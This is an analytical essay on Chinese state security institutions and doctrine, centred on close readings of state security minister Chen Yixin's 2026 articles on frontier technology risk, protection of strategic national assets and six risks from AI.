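# Chinese state security thinking on frontier technology risk and the protection of strategic national assets

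## The institutions, documents and concepts behind Chinese state security

In a long article dated 15 April 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for better assessment and prevention of the potential risks of frontier technology, and for special protection of the country's most valuable strategic assets. The article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, and Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *理论学习参考* (2026), a political study reader, includes the full Chinese text.

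Chen heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian ministry for intelligence and counter-espionage. The MSS is one of several bodies that deal with technology risk, and it operates under a doctrine that Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, set out in 2014.

### Who does what

Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, the Party body at the top of the state security system. It held its first meeting on 15 April 2014. Chen's *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article for the tenth anniversary of that meeting, bases the commission on the principle that the Party's Central Committee has ultimate authority over national security. After creating the commission, the Party issued regulations on its own leadership of security work and on the duties of Party committees, to settle who leads and who implements. The commission coordinates the work, and ministries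 and local committees carry it out. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes the commission as bringing an ever wider range of policy fields under central Party control.

China created the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 1983 by merging the counter-intelligence department of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, with the Party's Central Investigation Department. One motive, according to Greitens (2025) in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, was fear of foreign infiltration as the country opened its economy. The MSS now handles counter-intelligence, political security, some domestic surveillance, and foreign intelligence, which it gathers through human sources and hacking. Foreigners know it mostly for the hacking, since American agencies have attributed a series of sophisticated intrusions to groups affiliated with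 it. Greitens stresses that the MSS began as a domestic service and has kept that focus, watching foreign nationals in China and people from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. It also watches dissidents and minorities, perhaps because Chinese leaders believe that outsiders are behind them. The ministry's size is not publicly known. Greitens repeats the historian Calder Walton's figure of 800,000 staff, which comes from one anonymous FBI official.

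For most of the ministry's history, its local bureaus answered to both the MSS hierarchy and the local Party committee for police and courts, which controlled their staff numbers and most of their budget. A reform in 2016–17 put them under "vertical leadership" (垂直领导) and appears to have moved the power to appoint and oversee local officials into the ministry's own chain. Chen still lists improving this vertical system among the tasks in his 2026 article. He is well placed to push for this, having worked as a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s and later run a Party campaign to discipline the security services, including the MSS.

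Other bodies handle the everyday regulation of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and data and is the main regulator of generative AI. It serves as the office of a Party body on cyberspace. Xi said in February 2014 that this body's job was to coordinate the major questions of cybersecurity and digitisation across all fields, and to draw up national strategy, plans and policy for them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software. These remits overlap in practice and in what the bodies publish. For example, an article in which Chen warned of foreign "cyber hegemony", which China Daily reported on, appeared in a magazine affiliated with the CAC.

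The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank with direct ties to the MSS. It houses the country's leading research centre on Xi's security doctrine, and the two share staff. Fu (2024), for example, signs *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义*, a journal paper on the doctrine's theory and practice, as both a vice-president of CICIR and deputy secretary-general of the centre. CICIR's researchers write far more than the ministry does, and far more openly, so their work is useful to outsiders but also easy to read too much into.

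### The holistic approach and political security

Xi presented his doctrine, the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观), at the commission's first meeting. English versions also translate the Chinese term as the "overall national security outlook" or the "comprehensive state security concept". The Party wrote the doctrine into its basic strategy at its 2017 congress. In December 2020, Xi summed it up for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, in ten points that officials call the "ten adherences".

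At its core, the doctrine treats security as one system. It covers politics, the military, the economy, technology, food, data and many other fields, and holds that a failure in one can spread to others. The list of fields keeps growing. Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at CICIR whose analysis China Policy summarises, counts ten newly designated fields for the plan period 2026–30, among them AI, data, biology and, for the first time, low-altitude flight. Greitens points out that the doctrine also links domestic and external security by treating domestic unrest as something that foreign subversion can set off, which gives a ministry that hunts foreign agents at home an obvious role.

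Political security (政治安全) ranks first among the fields of national security. Chen defines it as the security of the regime, of the socialist system and of official ideology. In his 2024 article he calls it the lifeline of national security. The Chinese text also calls it the highest form of national security and the root of the rest, but this clause is missing from the English version in the online library of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), the State Council Information Office's white paper on national security, one heading makes the people's security the purpose of the work and the next puts political security first. Under Party doctrine the two cannot conflict by definition, because the people's security, political security and the national interest form an "organic unity".

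The ranking affects how officials are expected to handle technology. In the 2026 article, Chen tells them to stop risks in other fields from becoming political ones. By this logic, a chatbot that gives a forbidden account of Party history is a political risk, and so would be a wave of AI-related layoffs if it led to street protests.

The remaining principle is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Huang and Wang (2025), in *“统筹发展和安全”牵引国家安全学学科建设*, divide its history into three stages. Security came first in the early People's Republic, development came first after the reforms that began in 1978, and under Xi the state is to plan for both together. The Party put the principle into the guiding thought for the 2021–25 five-year plan and made it one of the principles for 2026–30. Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, gives Xi's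 version as "development is an absolute imperative and security is equally an absolute imperative". The first half is Deng Xiaoping's slogan. Chen Xiangyang says the explicit mention of security was added because officials have long favoured growth, and it should correct them.

The principle does not specify how to weigh development against security. The closest thing to a rule is the Politburo's statement in August 2025 that China must not sacrifice security for development, which a theory page in People's Daily (2025) repeated and explained that October. Within that limit, officials have room to argue, and they can cite the principle in good faith to support either more AI or more control over it.

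### How much weight a text carries

The issuer and form of a Chinese statement determine what it commits anyone to. The order below follows political weight, which differs from legal force. A leader's speech carries more political weight than a statute, but people can be imprisoned only under the statute.

| Kind of text | What it can commit the state to | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | A direction that every Party and state body must follow | Fix budgets, deadlines or penalties |
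| Party decision | Tasks for all Party organisations, and through them for ministries | Give firms and citizens precise legal duties |
| Five-year plan | Goals and projects across the government for five years | Guarantee delivery, or create offences |
| Law | Duties, powers and penalties | Tell anyone how strictly officials will apply it |
| White paper | The government's public position | Create duties, or disclose internal strategy |
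| Minister's signed article in *Qiushi* | The priorities of his own ministry | Bind other ministries |
| Ministry social-media post | A warning, or a ministry's account of a case | Commit the government as a whole |
| State-media commentary | Nothing new; it spreads and explains a settled line | Settle the line |
| Scholar's paper | Nothing | Stand in for policy, whoever employs the scholar |

Wording usually passes down this list, as the Party's recent campaign for "future industries" shows. In October 2025 a plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, named quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G as new sources of growth. On 30 January 2026 Xi spoke about future industries at a Politburo study session, a type of meeting that CSIS treats as an important sign of the leadership's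 priorities. *Qiushi* ran an excerpt of the speech as its lead article (Manoj, *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition*). The five-year plan included the same technologies. By June the science minister's own *Qiushi* article, *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance* (Yin, 2026), quoted the plenum and cited Xi's speech in its opening lines. A minister who repeats a phrase from a higher-level source is passing on policy, while a phrase with no such source may be his ministry's own emphasis or a policy that has yet to be announced.

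Some of these phrases are what RAND, the American research organisation, describes as *tifa* (提法), politically loaded formulas that Party media must repeat word for word because a change of wording would mean a change of judgement. A *tifa*'s importance comes from its place in Party documents rather than how often it is used. "Coordinating development and security" has such a place.

Party decisions carry force because Party departments must implement what the Central Committee decides, a rule Xi stated in speech extracts that China Daily (2025) published in English. Laws reach further, to companies and individuals. In 2024, Chen counted more than 20 dedicated national security laws, headed by the National Security Law of 2015, and over 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage, and Greitens notes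 that it was accompanied by detentions of foreign firms' employees and tighter limits on research data.

China's national security strategy would be the most informative document, but China has never published it, as the European Values Center's *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era* points out. Chen's 2024 article mentions a National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. The white paper of May 2025 fills part of the gap. Goto (2025), in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, calls it the first public document of its kind and reads it as an explanation of the authorities' position. The white paper is also shaped for its audience. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, Beijing writes its white papers for foreign as well as domestic readers and tends to pick the topics that worry foreigners most.

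A minister's *Qiushi* article carries a middling level of authority, which commentators tend to overstate. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) reports that readers generally take what the journal prints as a political guideline for the Party. That is fair for Xi's speeches, but the same issues also contain articles by academics, some of them critical of current practice, so an article's authority depends more on its author's office than on its appearance in *Qiushi*. Chen's article carries his name and his titles as minister and ministry Party secretary. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) calls it an editorial, which would wrongly make it a statement by the journal itself. The publication date also has little significance, because Chen usually publishes in *Qiushi* on 15 April, National Security Education Day.

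Still, people in the system have to read Chen. Within weeks, the propaganda department of the university's Party committee reprinted his article for study. It placed the article third, after a collection of Xi's sayings and Xi's speech on basic research, an order that roughly reflects their importance.

The MSS opened its account on WeChat, China's main messaging platform, on 31 July 2023, and its posts are livelier and more frequent than anything else it publishes. They represent only the ministry's position and are a poor guide to that of the government as a whole. During one China Development Forum, an annual meeting with foreign business leaders, the ministry posted a warning about espionage by foreign consultancies while Premier Li Qiang was promoting the country's openness. Greitens suggests that economic and security officials may have coordinated badly, or that the ministry may be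 willing to contradict other officials in public.

A scholar's affiliation with an institution does not show that the institution authorised the work. Fu's paper appeared in an academic journal, and in its opening note he thanks the anonymous reviewers and takes sole responsibility for the text. A paper by a CICIR vice-president probably stays within what the MSS finds acceptable, but the ministry did not necessarily order it or agree with every sentence.

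### Anquan, and what counts as frontier

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" mostly means protection from accidents and malfunctions, while "security" mostly means protection from an adversary. The surrounding words often make the meaning clear, as in 安全生产 (workplace safety) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity). When *anquan* is paired with "artificial intelligence", the meaning is ambiguous and the translator has to choose.

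In remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that China's AI should develop in a direction that is 有益、安全、公平: beneficial, *anquan* and fair. *Anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure". If Xi meant "safe", he wants systems that do not injure their users or escape their operators' control, a goal that a Western AI safety researcher could share. If he meant "secure", he wants systems that foreign states cannot sabotage, spy through or cut off, and that do not endanger Party rule. The word's position between "beneficial" and "fair" favours "safe", but the first half of the same sentence, on self-reliance and mobilising the whole nation's resources, favours "secure". A Chinese listener need not choose, and Xi may well have meant both, so a translator who uses only one of the two English words is already interpreting him.

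The term 国家安全 can be translated as "national security" or "state security". Translators have settled on "national" for the commission and "state" for the ministry, so in English the two bodies seem to deal with different things, even though both Chinese names contain the same term.

"Frontier" is also difficult to translate, because in English "frontier AI" means only the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Chinese has an equivalent, 前沿人工智能, which Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, with large models as their example. But Chen's term in April 2026 was 前沿科技, frontier science and technology, which is a much larger category. In Huanqiu's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, a discussion of the new five-year plan, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences describes future industries as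 driven by frontier technology (前沿技术) and counts quantum computing, fusion, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces among them. Chen's phrase includes AI, but it might also include a fusion reactor or a gene-editing laboratory, so translating it as "frontier AI" makes his warning narrower than it was.

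## What the state security minister wrote in April 2026

Chen's call to assess the risks of frontier technology is fifteen characters long, in an article that fills six pages of the study reader from Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It comes in the last sentence of the second of three parts, after Taiwan, terrorism and foreign spies. Chen does not explain it or use the term "frontier technology" anywhere else in the article. Readers have to infer what he meant from the wording, the sentence's position and what he wrote on other occasions.

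### Six threats and six struggles

The first part of the article restates the doctrine of coordinating development and security. The third part covers the state security system's own ability to give early warning, act more quickly and do strategic research. It also sets out eight "projects" (工程) for building up the ministry, which range from legal work to publicity.

Chen opens the second part with the "external challenges" (外部挑战) facing China, which he wants the country to meet with six "struggles" (斗争). He then surveys the world in six passages, each describing the threat that one of the struggles is meant to counter. Chen does not say that the passages match the struggles, but their order makes it fairly clear. Both lists follow the same order, except that subversion comes fifth in the survey and first among the struggles, presumably because political security outranks everything else.

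| Struggle against | Threat in Chen's survey | What Chen calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion (反颠覆) | Foreign forces that want to "westernise" and divide China and end Party rule | Strike at "colour revolutions" and "street politics"; keep other risks from turning political |
| Hegemony (反霸权) | States that revive "imperialist" methods, from invasion to extreme pressure | Hit back in tariff, trade, technology and opinion wars; keep talking to the major powers |
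| Separatism (反分裂) | Arms sales to Taiwan; sanctions over Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong | Punish "Taiwan independence" diehards; advance unification |
| Terrorism (反恐怖) | Five years of rising attacks, over 95% of them in regions where China's overseas interests are concentrated | Warn and protect Chinese citizens and organisations abroad |
| Espionage (反间谍) | Foreign services that treat China as a main target and keep finding new channels | Root out moles; improve export controls and security reviews; control risks in "emerging fields"; secure food, energy, supply chains and infrastructure |
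| Blockade (反封锁) | A great-power technology contest at its fiercest stage, with AI already at work in the Iran war | Promote AI; break chokepoints; assess frontier risks; protect strategic assets; prevent theft |

Chen fits a very wide agenda under six headings, which cover more than their names suggest. For example, he puts food supply under counter-espionage, though the two have little to do with each other. The heading above a phrase is therefore only limited evidence of what the phrase means.

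The bilingual version of Chen (2026) on Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates 封锁 as "blockades". The English word suggests warships, but everything Chen puts under the counter-blockade heading concerns technology. He mentions straits and shipping routes separately, in his survey's passage on the world economy. Yi, He and Zhang (2026) use the word in the same way in *坚决打赢关键核心技术攻坚战*, an article for the armed forces' newspaper PLA Daily. They write of blockade and counter-blockade in key technologies, and their examples are embargoes on advanced technology, cuts in the supply of core components, and limits on exchanges of skilled people.

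### The sentence clause by clause

After naming the counter-blockade struggle, Chen lists seven measures and a purpose. The first four are about developing technology. China is to promote AI research, the AI industry and the use of AI across the board. It is to concentrate on "chokepoint" technologies, and to do more original research and more work on key core technologies. It is also to solve the problem of technology that it cannot get by asking, buying or begging (要不来、买不来、讨不来).

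That last phrase is a stock formula, and Chen puts it in quotation marks. Yi, He and Zhang repeat it almost word for word in June. Xi made much the same point in April 2016, when he said that China could not obtain core technology by opening its market to foreign firms or by paying for it. In the same remarks he warned against research behind closed doors, because China would learn how far behind it was only by competing against strong opponents. Chen leaves out this warning. Yi, He and Zhang still find bottlenecks in high-end chips and basic software, and heavy dependence on imports for some key equipment and parts.

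The other three measures are about guarding things:

- 加强前沿科技潜在风险研判和防范: strengthen the assessment and prevention of potential risks of frontier technology;
- 开展“国之重器”专项保护: carry out special protection of the "weighty vessels of the state";
- 预警防范境外窃取我关键资源和核心技术风险: warn of and prevent foreign theft of China's key resources and core technologies.

The purpose comes last and covers all seven: to secure China's self-reliance in science and technology "at a high level".

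The part of the sentence about building mostly restates policy that belongs to other ministries, while the part about guarding is much closer to the MSS's own work, though Chen names no responsible body for any of it.

Chen wants to "strengthen" (加强) risk assessment, which implies that someone already does it. The word for assessment, 研判, combines "study" and "judge". He uses it again in the third part of the article, where he asks for research teams that can project how a situation will develop, so here it means something like an analyst's forecast. The wording does not suggest the technical testing that an AI laboratory or safety institute carries out on a model, but it does not rule it out.

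The word for prevention, 防范, is less helpful because Chen uses it elsewhere in the article both for dangers that involve an enemy and for dangers that need not. He applies it to hostile forces and terrorist attacks, but also to "grey rhinos", which are large, visible dangers that people ignore.

For the strategic assets, Chen uses a different verb, 开展 ("carry out"), which goes with organised activities. So does 专项 ("special"), which here means "for a single purpose". In his 2024 article he used 专项 for special operations against spies (反间谍专项行动). He is therefore asking for a dedicated protection programme, which is more specific than asking for the assets to be guarded especially well. He does not list the assets or mention a budget.

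The theft clause is the clearest of the three because Chen says that foreigners would do the stealing and names what they would take. Only the term "key resources" is unclear. He may mean minerals such as rare earths, which his survey includes among the things major powers fight over, or something less tangible such as data.

Chen's sentence covers both blockade, in which foreign states withhold technology from China, and theft, in which they take technology that China has. He must therefore think that China has technology worth stealing. Yi, He and Zhang say so openly. They want China to extend its strengths as well as repair its weaknesses, and they think it can be first to break through in some emerging fields.

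### Pillars, treasures or strategic assets

国之重器 (*guo zhi zhongqi*) literally means "the weighty vessels of the state". The image comes from the bronze ritual vessels that stood for a ruler's power in ancient China. People now use the phrase for things that give the country its strength. English has no equivalent, so every translation changes the meaning somewhat.

"Pillars of the nation" suggests whatever holds up the economy, such as a large bank or the car industry. "National treasures" suggests museum pieces that are precious because they are old and rare. "Strategic assets" is better, but it sounds like physical things, perhaps military ones. The CSIS translation of Chen's 2024 article uses "critical national assets", which resembles "critical infrastructure" and might make readers think of power stations. Chen deals with major infrastructure separately, and in 2026 he puts it under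 another struggle.

Xi's usage narrows the range of possible meanings. At a national conference on cybersecurity and digitisation in April 2018, he said that core technology is a 国之重器 (核心技术是国之重器) and called for faster breakthroughs in information technology. The Huazhong reader reprints the remark a few pages before Chen's article. Yi, He and Zhang say the same of "key core technologies" in 2026. In both uses, a weighty vessel can be knowledge or a capability, such as knowing how to make an advanced chip, as well as a physical machine.

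Xi includes core technology among the "weighty vessels" but does not list what else belongs there, and people also use the phrase for great projects and pieces of equipment. Chen names "core technologies" separately in the next clause, so he may mean a wider group by "weighty vessels", or he may only be repeating himself. "Strategic national assets" is a fair translation as long as the reader counts know-how among the assets. On that reading, a leading Chinese AI model and the methods behind it could qualify, but Chen does not say that they do.

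### What had changed since 2024

Much of the April 2026 sentence had already appeared, in separate places, in an article Chen wrote for *Qiushi* in April 2024. He listed five struggles there, all of those in the table except the one against blockade. He put both the campaign for key core technologies and self-reliance under the struggle against hegemony. Under counter-espionage, he called for priority protection of "国之重器等", the weighty vessels *and the like*. The English version at CSIS omits "and the like", which makes the category look more closed than it was. Elsewhere in the article, he listed AI with biology and data among the "non-traditional" security risks that officials had to control.

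Over the following two years, Chen became more concerned about foreign restrictions on technology. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) describes a September 2025 article in which he called the suppression of China's cyber technology industry and attempts to block its international cooperation the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. On 8 December, Study Times, another Party journal, published a longer piece in which Chen (2025) applied the October plenum's decisions to security work.

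StratNews Global's *China’s Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan* summarizes the December article in English. In that article, Chen warned of attempts to cut China off from advanced technology and disrupt its supply chains, and he raised key technologies, strategic resources and industrial systems to core security priorities. But he still counted five struggles. StratNews Global mistakenly presents the five as new in that article, though the same five appear in his April 2024 article.

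So the sixth struggle first appeared in this series of articles between December 2025 and April 2026. Chen filled it mostly with older material, moving core technology from the struggle against hegemony and the weighty vessels from counter-espionage. The demand to protect strategic assets is therefore about two years old, though some reports present it as new. The "special protection" wording, however, is new compared with 2024.

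Two other changes matter more for AI. In 2024 Chen treated AI mainly as a risk to control and a tool for his own ministry. In 2026 his first request under the new heading is to promote AI. He mentions AI by name four times in the 2026 article but never calls it a risk outright. He describes it as a force behind a new industrial revolution, an influence on war and even on the form of human civilisation, an industry to promote, and a means of modernising state security work.

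The other change is the clause on frontier technology, which has no counterpart in the 2024 article. A summary in English is not detailed enough to show whether Chen used the phrase in December. In the 2026 article he quotes several phrases from the October plenum, none of which concerns frontier technology, so the clause is more likely to reflect his ministry's own emphasis, though he could have taken it from a document he does not cite.

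### What "potential risks" could mean

The clause is ambiguous because its grammar doesn't show how the technology and the risk are related. 前沿科技潜在风险 is a string of nouns and an adjective, literally "frontier technology potential risk". The English phrase "dam risk" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean the risk that the dam bursts and floods a town or the risk that someone blows up the dam. The risk in the Chinese phrase could be harm that the technology does, harm that someone does to China's technology, or harm to China from a rival's lead.

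Chen may have meant harm that the technology does, such as an AI system that makes hacking easy or a modified organism that escapes from a laboratory. This reading fits the word "potential" (潜在), since such harms may not have happened yet. It also fits his 2024 article, which listed AI and biology among the risks. The best evidence is an article on AI that Chen published in September 2026. According to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), he called for scientific assessment of the potential risks *brought by* emerging technologies (新兴技术带来的潜在风险). The verb 研判 and the phrase 潜在风险 are the same as in April, and the added words "brought by" make the technology the source of the risk. However, the newspaper paraphrases Chen at this point, so the exact words may be the reporter's. The September article was also about AI alone and had no counter-blockade heading.

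That heading is the main reason to doubt this reading. Chen presents all six struggles as answers to external challenges, and the two clauses that follow are about protecting Chinese assets from outsiders. In that context, "potential risks of frontier technology" could well mean the risk that foreign agencies steal or sabotage China's most advanced work. But the theft clause already covers this more clearly. That overlap would almost settle the matter in a statute, where lawyers assume that each clause adds something, but party prose can repeat itself. Earlier in the same sentence, Chen calls for work on "chokepoint key technologies" and then on "key core technologies", which are nearly the same thing. The word "potential" also fits theft badly, since Chen's survey describes foreign espionage against China as already widespread and getting worse.

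The third candidate is that China's rivals get ahead. The survey passage paired with the counter-blockade struggle supports this reading, because in it Chen describes technology as a contest between great powers, with high technology as the main battlefield. Other official writers also call a technological gap a danger in its own right. Yi, He and Zhang describe weaknesses in key technologies as a potentially fatal "hidden danger" (隐患), a term close in meaning to "potential risk". In the September article that 联合早报 covers, Chen includes foreign monopoly of AI technology among the risks of AI.

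However, assessing a rival's lead would not prevent it. China would have to catch up, which Chen already calls for in the first half of the sentence. The foreign lead in advanced chips is also a current problem for China, not a "potential" one. The reading works better if it is narrowed to a fear of a surprise foreign breakthrough in a field where no country yet leads. An intelligence service would naturally watch for such breakthroughs, and this would fit Chen's use of 研判 in the sense of forecasting.

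Official writers do not always keep these meanings apart. Guangming Daily (2026), *加强新兴领域国家安全能力建设*, discusses the emerging fields, including AI, that the new five-year plan singles out for security work. It first treats these fields as a source of new security threats, because technology drives them and their risks compound. Elsewhere it describes a strategic danger, because whoever gains an early advantage in emerging technology gains the initiative in competition between states. It does not mark the shift between the two meanings. The article came out two months after Chen's and is by someone else, so it is evidence of how officials and scholars use such words, not of what Chen had in mind.

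The clause most likely refers mainly to harm that the technology does. With that meaning, the fifteen characters add something to the rest of the sentence and agree with what Chen wrote before and after. Theft is the least likely meaning. On this reading, the counter-blockade heading and the closing words on self-reliance show that Chen cares about such harm because it could weaken China in a contest with other states. His concern would then extend to harm from foreign systems, including harm that a foreign state inflicts on purpose, where the first meaning overlaps with the third.

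Chen does not say whether he means technology made in China, abroad, or both. His clause could justify checks on Chinese AI companies only if he includes Chinese technology. He also does not indicate how severe the harms might be. In the ordinary sense of the words, potential risks of frontier technology include both an AI system escaping human control and a leak of customer data, and the article gives no reason to think he had the first in mind. "Frontier technology" is broad enough that AI may not have been his main example, although he names AI, and no other technology, at the start of the same sentence. He did not set out which risks he meant until the September article, and then only for AI.

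## The six AI risks named by the Ministry of State Security

Chen published his list of AI risks on Sunday 13 September 2026, in an article on how China should govern the technology. It appeared on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. The magazine's eighth issue of the year carries the same text, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (*國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰*, 2026). China's annual cybersecurity week opened in Jinan the day after the article appeared online, with the "intelligent era" as its theme (Wei, *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”*, 2026).

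Chen first goes through Xi's instructions on AI under eight headings. One of these makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", in Cowhig's English version, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). The risks follow in six short paragraphs, which the Chinese finance site JRJ reprinted in full as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

Each paragraph opens with a heading that pairs an adverb with a verb. AI "systemically affects" the political security environment, "disruptively upgrades" cyber attack and defence, and "amplifies at scale" the theft and leaking of secrets. It "monopolistically aggravates" imbalances in technological development, "structurally shocks" the system of social governance and "fundamentally transforms" military struggle. The adverbs are there partly for rhythm, but "upgrades", "amplifies" and "aggravates" imply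 that a problem already exists. Chen thus presents AI as adding to the trouble China already had with hacking, espionage and foreign technology restrictions.

| Risk | Who acts | What AI contributes | What it affects | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | "Hostile forces" and people "with ulterior motives" | Cheap fake media and automated accounts | Public opinion | Threat to political, institutional and ideological security |
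| Cyberattack | Some states and organisations | Fast discovery of software flaws; automated attacks | Critical information infrastructure | Serious hidden dangers |
| Data leakage | Foreign intelligence agencies; careless Chinese users | Automated collection and profiling; foreign AI products that take in sensitive data | State data, trade secrets, personal information | Large-scale loss of data abroad |
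| Technological monopoly | "Countries concerned" that lead in AI | A lead that lets them restrict others | Other countries' access to technology | Split supply chains and unequal development |
| Strain on social governance | Nobody in particular | Opaque and automated decisions; poisoned data | Public trust, law and ethics | Rules that fail to constrain AI |
| Changed warfare | Whoever has the better algorithms | More precise perception, judgement and strikes | The battlefield | The weaker side loses the initiative |

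The passages on opinion, hacking and espionage describe someone using AI against China, but in the passage on monopoly the harm comes from governments that restrict access to AI, not from AI itself. Chen does not name these governments, but 联合早报 takes him to mean the United States.

He is most specific about hacking, citing two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase. But he does not allege that anyone has used them against China, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

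Chen gives no probabilities and does not claim to rank the six risks by severity. Political security comes first because the doctrine puts it first. The top three risks, opinion manipulation, hacking and espionage, are also the main work of the MSS, while export controls, social governance and war belong mostly to other parts of the state. The order may therefore reflect his ministry's responsibilities as much as his view of the dangers.

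### Why cheap fakes count as a political threat

Chen begins the paragraph on political security by writing that, by June 2026, AI products had more than 500 million users in China and processed over 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on an average day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone reads or types, so most of the traffic presumably comes from businesses and from software that calls the models automatically. The figures show that AI is very widely used, but they are little evidence of how many fake videos people see, and Chen does not explain the connection. He may mean only that everyone now has access to the tools for making fakes.

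Chen writes that hostile forces can use deepfakes (fabricated audio or video, often of real people), AI-made text and images, and "smart water armies" (智能水军) to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread "harmful information" and stir up antagonism. "Water army" is Chinese slang for paid posters who flood a website with comments, and the "smart" kind uses automated accounts instead of people. Chen calls these activities "public-opinion warfare" (舆论战) and "cognitive warfare" (认知战) against China, and a direct threat to its political, institutional and ideological security.

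Chen defines neither kind of warfare. Public-opinion warfare is the older term, which China's armed forces have used since 2003 for one of their "three warfares", along with psychological and legal warfare. It is mainly a contest over whose account of an event people hear and accept. Cognitive warfare is broader and targets how people perceive and judge events in general, including whom they trust. The idea is still unsettled among Chinese specialists. *认知域的智能博弈* (He and Li, 2026), a paper from the People's Public Security University on AI and intelligence work in the "cognitive domain", criticizes earlier research for fragmented frameworks and remedies that are hard to put into practice.

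In his article's paragraph on war, Chen also lists the shaping of cognition alongside target recognition and decision support as military uses of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He therefore treats the manipulation of beliefs as subversion in peacetime and as part of combat in wartime.

Chen's definition of political security helps explain how a fake video could be linked to a government's survival. Its three parts match the three kinds of security in his September sentence almost exactly. Because ideology is one of them, a false story that turns people against the Party's account of events does damage under this definition as soon as they believe it, even if no riot follows.

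Fakes also threaten the authority of official speech. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that a deepfake of a Chinese official, or a false belief that Xi had made some announcement, could sow chaos. The danger is probably greater in China than in a country where politicians contradict one another every day, because Chinese officials take their direction from the exact words of their leaders and could mistake a forged speech for an instruction.

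The CAC's enforcement shows a similar concern with authority. In June 2026 it announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to make false military information. Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, reports that the regulator objected that this content harmed the military's image as well as misleading the public.

Rumours and paid posters are much older than generative AI, so the new elements in Chen's account are the low cost and the volume. A water army of people has to be paid, and its members tend to paste the same text repeatedly, which makes them easier to find. In his comment before the translation, Cowhig describes networks that could produce "persuasive, differentiated and apparently human discourse" at industrial scale. If every post is different, censors have to judge posts one at a time instead of deleting copies of a known text. False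 material can also enter the training data of later models, which may then repeat it to people who never saw the original. Chen's brief account does not discuss these mechanisms, but they make his claim more plausible.

His explanation of how AI can be used for cognitive warfare is much stronger than his evidence that this is happening. He says foreigners are already using AI this way against China, but in the paragraph he describes no particular campaign, names no foreign agency and gives no number of fakes.

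Chen may not mean only foreigners, since "people with ulterior motives" (别有用心之人) is a stock expression that fits a domestic critic as well as a foreign agent. Some English accounts lose this ambiguity. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) attributes the abuse to "adversaries", while China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) keeps both groups with "hostile forces and malicious actors". Chen also lists "harmful information" separately from rumours, so the material need not be false. A Chinese citizen who used AI to make an accurate but unwelcome film about a local scandal could fall under his description. The distinction between domestic and foreign actors matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the doctrine links unrest at home to foreign subversion.

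The CAC's concerns are broader still. On 30 April 2026 it announced a four-month campaign against improper AI content. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists targets including disinformation, violations of children's rights, distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade material that the regulator calls "digital swill". Officials were also to examine how large models handle registration and safety review. Chen's paragraph on political security is about people who deliberately misuse AI. He does not mention the behaviour of the models themselves, such as a Chinese chatbot giving a forbidden answer to an innocent question.

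Chen's wording is also a little narrower than some of the headlines. Infobae reports a warning that AI could directly threaten the Party's hold on power. That fairly conveys what "political security" means, but in the Chinese text the direct threat comes from the people who wage the campaign. Chen writes only that AI itself "affects" the environment for political security.

### What the article says about society

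"Social governance" (社会治理) is the Party's term for the everyday management of society, including neighbourhood services, dispute resolution and public order. Chen writes that AI makes this work much more uncertain. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify existing social prejudices, and the misuse of personal information may cause a crisis of trust among users. It is also hard to say who is responsible for automated decisions.

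He gives each of these problems only a clause. If a city used AI to decide who receives a housing subsidy, for example, the system might turn down applicants from one district far more often than others because somebody had planted false records in its training data ("poisoning") or because the data reflected old prejudices. The clerk could not explain the refusals because he could not see how the model reached them. If an applicant complained, the clerk would blame the software, the developer would blame the data, and nobody would be responsible for correcting the problem.

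Such a case harms citizens first and the state later. Chen does not write that such grievances could lead to protests, but in April he told officials to keep risks in other fields from turning political. He is therefore unlikely to see a loss of public trust as a private matter between a company and its customers.

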